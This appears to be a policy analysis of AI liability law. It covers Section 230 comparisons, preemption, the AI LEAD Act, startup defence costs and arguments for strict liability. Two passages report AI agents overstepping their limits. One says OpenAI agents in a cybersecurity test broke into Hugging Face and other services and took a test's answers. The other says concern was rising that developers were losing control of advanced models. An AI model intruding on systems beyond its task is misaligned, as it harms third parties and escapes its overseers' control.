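Carson testified on March 18, 2026, at a Senate hearing for Section 230's anniversary. He criticized the preemption proposals in Congress, which he considered effectively a federal immunity for AI, and did not mention the White House framework. He said that in 1996, when only 7% of Americans had internet access, Congress gave a young industry broad protection without knowing what it would become. Courts then never developed rules on when platforms should pay for harm, he said, and Congress found the law almost impossible to change.

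Engine and Carson disagree about early dismissal. Engine values it because it spares small companies ruinous legal bills, while Carson's concern is that when a case ends early, no court works out what the company should have done. Both effects are real, and which matters more probably depends on how many of the dismissed claims had merit. Carson's concern would matter more under a similar rule for AI developers, since courts have had little time to decide what reasonable care in building a model looks like.

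Tummarello's own testimony supports Carson's point that such laws are hard to undo. She opposed letting Section 230 expire partly because Congress might never agree on a replacement. If that is right, Congress would have similar trouble correcting an AI immunity that turned out to be too broad.

Carson goes too far, however, in assuming that preemption must take away people's right to sue. Congress could override state laws written specifically for AI and leave ordinary negligence claims intact. Engine says the White House framework also specifies areas that preemption should not touch.

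Carson would accept preemption if Congress replaced the state laws with a real federal framework. He suggested liability standards that agencies could adjust by level of risk, mandatory insurance, and safe harbors for companies that submit to outside review. Engine proposed something close to these safe harbors in 2023. They also resemble the part of Section 230 that Carson likes, the protection for good-faith moderation, because they would reward developers for taking precautions. The White House clause, read broadly, would protect developers whether or not they took precautions.

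### What Congress has done since

Congress does not appear to have enacted the third-party clause. Engine had expected difficulty because House Democrats were sceptical of the framework and Senate Republicans were divided. One of those Republicans, Marsha Blackburn, had helped defeat an earlier attempt at preemption and then offered a rival package. In late June, Engine's *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026) still described a "growing patchwork" of state rules. In August, Axios reported that federal AI legislation was moving slowly, which left lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress.

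LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September, members of Congress were floating new proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their most advanced models. The third-party clause has little bearing on that problem, because if a model breaks into a computer system without anyone telling it to, there is no third party for the developer to blame.

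## Product liability, strict liability and the cost to startups

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would give people a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability rules. The White House later proposed roughly the opposite. The act's effect on startups would depend on whom it counts as a developer and how much it costs to defend even a weak case.

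### What the AI LEAD Act would do

*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, lists four claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and supplying a defective or unreasonably dangerous product. The last claim comes closest to strict liability because it concerns the state of the product more than the developer's conduct.

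Individuals could sue under the Act, alone or as a class, as could state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections. The Act would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment, so a startup could face claims over a product it released before the law existed.

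A company that only deploys someone else's AI system would face less risk of liability. The bill would treat it as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss it from the case, provided the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed.

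The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This would help a startup whose supplier uses its terms of service to try to shift all the risk onto the startup. But open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, and if a court found such a disclaimer unreasonable, companies would have one more reason not to give models away.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and Hawley was pitching new liability legislation a year later. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

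### Product claims under existing law

Plaintiffs are already suing AI companies without a new liability statute. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her teenage son died by suicide. According to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), the company moved to dismiss the case in January 2025, arguing that the First Amendment bars liability for harmful speech, as it had in earlier suits over music and video games. In May, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

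The judge also allowed claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. That matters for Engine's argument because it suggests that a company can sometimes be held liable for an app that someone else built with its model. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued for product liability and negligence over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that he had misused the product and violated its terms. In both cases the person harmed was the user, so neither tests whether a developer should be liable when a user harms someone else.

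### What one lawsuit would cost

Suppose the startup in the fraud case had fine-tuned an open-weight model instead of licensing one, and the defrauded woman sues it. Engine puts the average seed-stage startup's budget at about $55,000 a month, a figure from 2021 that it was still using in 2025. Engine's *2022 Startup Policy Agenda* (2022) derives the figure by dividing the average amount these startups had raised, $1.2 million, by their average age, 22 months. This ignores revenue and any money still in the bank, so the figure is a rough guide.

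The defence costs come from Engine's *Section 230*, which is based on interviews with lawyers who handle suits over user speech. Engine published the figures in 2019 and confirmed them in 2021, according to its *Startups, Content Moderation, and Section 230*. Dividing the figures by $55,000 gives the number of months of spending that each stage would consume.

| Stage | Cost of defence | Months of spending |
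|---|---|---|
| Answering a demand letter | up to about $3,000 | under 0.1 |
| Motion to dismiss | $15,000–$80,000 | 0.3–1.5 |
| Early motion for summary judgment (a ruling without trial) | $15,000–$150,000 or more | 0.3–2.7 |
| Through discovery (exchanging evidence) | $100,000–$500,000 or more | 1.8–9.1 |

The fraud case would probably reach discovery, because determining whether a model's design was defective, or whether fine-tuning weakened its refusals, requires documents and expert witnesses. Experts are expensive, so the cost of a product liability case could exceed Engine's figures.

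According to Engine's *Moderator Mayhem*, one legal bill in the hundreds of thousands would put the average seed-stage startup out of business. That is easy to believe of a $500,000 bill, which would equal 42% of everything the startup had ever raised. A $100,000 bill would hurt, but a company that had just raised money could survive it. Insurance would help if the policy covered AI.

Tummarello (2024) told Congress that suing rarely takes much money up front, because lawyers often work for a share of the proceeds. That is true of large claims, but a one-third share of $40,000 is about $13,000, and few lawyers would take a case that costs six figures to bring for that. The woman would probably never sue on her own. The startup has more to fear from a class action on behalf of hundreds of victims, or from a state attorney general.

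A reply posted on Hyperdimensional argues that legal costs probably hurt the injured person more than the developer, and that the solution is to make litigation cheaper rather than erase liability for negligent developers. This seems right, although cheaper litigation would also lead to more lawsuits.

### Whether the startup would count as a developer

The AI LEAD Act defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The sponsors' summary does not specify how much fine-tuning counts as substantial modification. A startup that fine-tuned a model on a few hundred examples to make it more polite could argue that it had changed very little, but it would struggle to make that argument if the tuning had also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

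That argument may not matter, because the bill's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover the startup's own app, which the startup designed, coded and owns. On that reading, the startup is a developer no matter how little it changed the underlying model. Engine says most startups build on foundation models (large general-purpose models), often by fine-tuning them, so the bill could treat many small companies as developers.

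This is partly fair, because the startup chose its customers and could have acted on complaints about them, while the company that released the open-weight model had no way of knowing who was using it.

Even if a court treated the startup as a mere deployer, the startup could still have to pay, for example if its model came from a Chinese lab. The bill would require foreign developers to name a US agent to receive legal papers, but a lab that just posts its weights online has little reason to comply, and naming an agent wouldn't make it pay. The startup would then be liable in the lab's place. It could seek reimbursement, but a claim against a company beyond the court's reach is worth very little. Startups could avoid this by choosing models from solvent American companies, which would help the firms Engine doesn't want the law to favour.

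The fraudster also counts as a deployer, and his intentional misuse would make him liable as a developer. Engine wants this result, since the law would be pursuing the bad actor. But if the startup's product was also defective and contributed to the loss, the court could hold them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either and would collect from whichever she could find.

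### Whether liability favours large firms

Engine's worry about entrenchment also appears in Andreessen Horowitz's *a guide to crafting a liability regime*. It argues that if plaintiffs consistently win cases over misuse of general-purpose tools, AI development might be limited to "the largest players with the deepest pockets".

This is clearly right about the cost of defence. A $300,000 legal bill is more than five months' spending for the average seed-stage startup but trivial for Google. Damages work differently, because a large developer has more users whom its products could harm, and plaintiffs' lawyers prefer a defendant who can pay.

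Small firms have the advantage when the harm is very large, because they can go bankrupt. If a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 million disaster, the expected harm is $500,000, and precautions that remove the risk are worth up to that much. A developer rich enough to pay in full has a reason to take them. A startup with $1.2 million to lose faces an expected loss of only $1,200, so it can skip the precautions and undercut its careful competitor.

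There is some evidence that firms respond to this. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that liability for long-term hazards had led to more small companies in dangerous industries, apparently because large companies shifted risky work to smaller ones to protect their own assets.

So Engine's claim holds for ordinary lawsuits but probably fails for catastrophes. Engine is right to worry about ordinary lawsuits, since a fair number of startups may face one and most will never cause a catastrophe. But the risk of such lawsuits is a poor argument against a rule that applies only to catastrophes, unless the rule also leads large developers to withhold the models that startups use.

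Compulsory insurance would deal with much of the problem. If plaintiffs sued one in 50 such startups each year and the average defence cost $300,000, the expected cost would be $6,000 per startup, or about 1% of its annual spending. Damages and the insurer's margin would add to that, but a startup can budget for a premium more easily than for a lawsuit. Insurance would also make a firm with few assets pay something in advance for the risks it creates. But insurers have little data on AI disasters. If they refused to cover a startup, the requirement would work like a licence that private companies could deny, and Engine objects to licensing more than to almost anything else.

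An exemption for small companies would remove their legal bills, but it would leave their victims without compensation and give the companies less reason to be careful. It might also tempt large developers to put risky projects into small subsidiaries. A threshold based on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, avoids some of these problems because a small company with a dangerous model would still be liable.

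### Weil's case for strict liability, and its limits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, favours strict liability for advanced AI because he thinks negligence law would leave much of the risk uncovered. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution, release the model anyway and owe nothing for the harm it caused. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The developer would then have to consider whether to release the model at all, as well as how carefully.

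The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil, presents two advantages of liability, which are that a company's exposure grows with the risks it takes and that courts can adapt existing law without waiting for a legislature. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a related argument that liability is indispensable because experts disagree so deeply about how dangerous AI is. The reasoning seems to be that legislators don't have to settle the disagreement first. A developer that is confident its model is safe should expect to pay little.

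Engine's cost figures are the best reply to this argument. Even under strict liability, a startup with a safe product can spend $100,000 proving it did not cause the harm.

Weil treats misuse differently from harm that a model causes on its own. A 2025 Rhode Island bill he has promoted would apply strict liability mainly where a model does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen that conduct. The bank impersonator intended the fraud, so the woman would still have to prove carelessness or a defect. On misuse, Weil's position is therefore closer to Engine's than "strict liability" suggests.

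He also accepts that no company could pay for the worst disasters. He would require developers to carry insurance and allow punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. This works only if smaller cases happen first.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that liability alone is inadequate and can discourage firms from investigating risks. A developer that tests for a dangerous capability and finds one has created evidence for a future plaintiff and can no longer say it didn't know. Strict liability reduces this problem because ignorance is no defence, but what the company knew could still affect punitive damages. A legal duty to test and report would address the problem more directly, and so might a safe harbor like the one Engine once proposed.

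In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports holding AI companies liable but calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation. That is too strong, because the threat of an ordinary negligence suit already gives companies some reason to be careful. But he is right to object when people on what he calls the "technolibertarian right" use liability as an argument against regulation.

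### Harm done by a developer's own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents also got into several other services. The reported loss of data was fairly harmless, as the agents had taken the answers to a test of hacking skills.

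Engine's main objection to liability is weak here. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the test, so it has no customer to blame. Porcaro argues that courts should apply the rule for ultrahazardous activities, because advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can eliminate. Porcaro's argument is much stronger for a company's own experiments than for misuse, since the company can decline to run an experiment it can't contain.

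Existing law may address some AI harms without strict liability. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. As described, the complaint is about carelessness, so the evidence that OpenAI took days to notice the attack would matter a good deal.

Hugging Face was the victim here, and many startups depend on it for open models. But a startup that runs agents could also be the defendant in such a case. If its customer-service agent broke into a bank's computers without anyone asking it to, the startup and the company that trained the model would each have some control over what happened, and a rule about third-party misuse would not settle which of them should pay.

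### The Senate push and the objections

By mid-September, Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that two weeks later the talks had stalled.

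At a September 30 hearing, Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. But Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described a bipartisan push at the hearing to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators wanted liability to cover misuse as well as rogue agents, even though a developer has far more control over its own agents than over a stranger's crimes.

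Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, followed on October 7 with a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm. Engine opened a post published the same month, *Getting liability questions right matters for startup innovation*, by observing that the midterm campaign had not stopped policymakers from proposing new AI rules.

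Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* makes one of the weaker objections to strict liability, arguing that the AI LEAD Act would have discouraged the experimentation behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It is hard to think who would have sued over AlphaFold, and Google could have afforded the legal costs.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises more serious objections: strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last should worry startups most. If a developer has to pay for whatever a startup's customers do with its model, it may prefer to sell the customer-service product itself, so that it can set the safeguards and keep the revenue. A rule covering only agents the developer runs would create much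 less of this pressure, because the developer would owe nothing extra for supplying a model to someone else.
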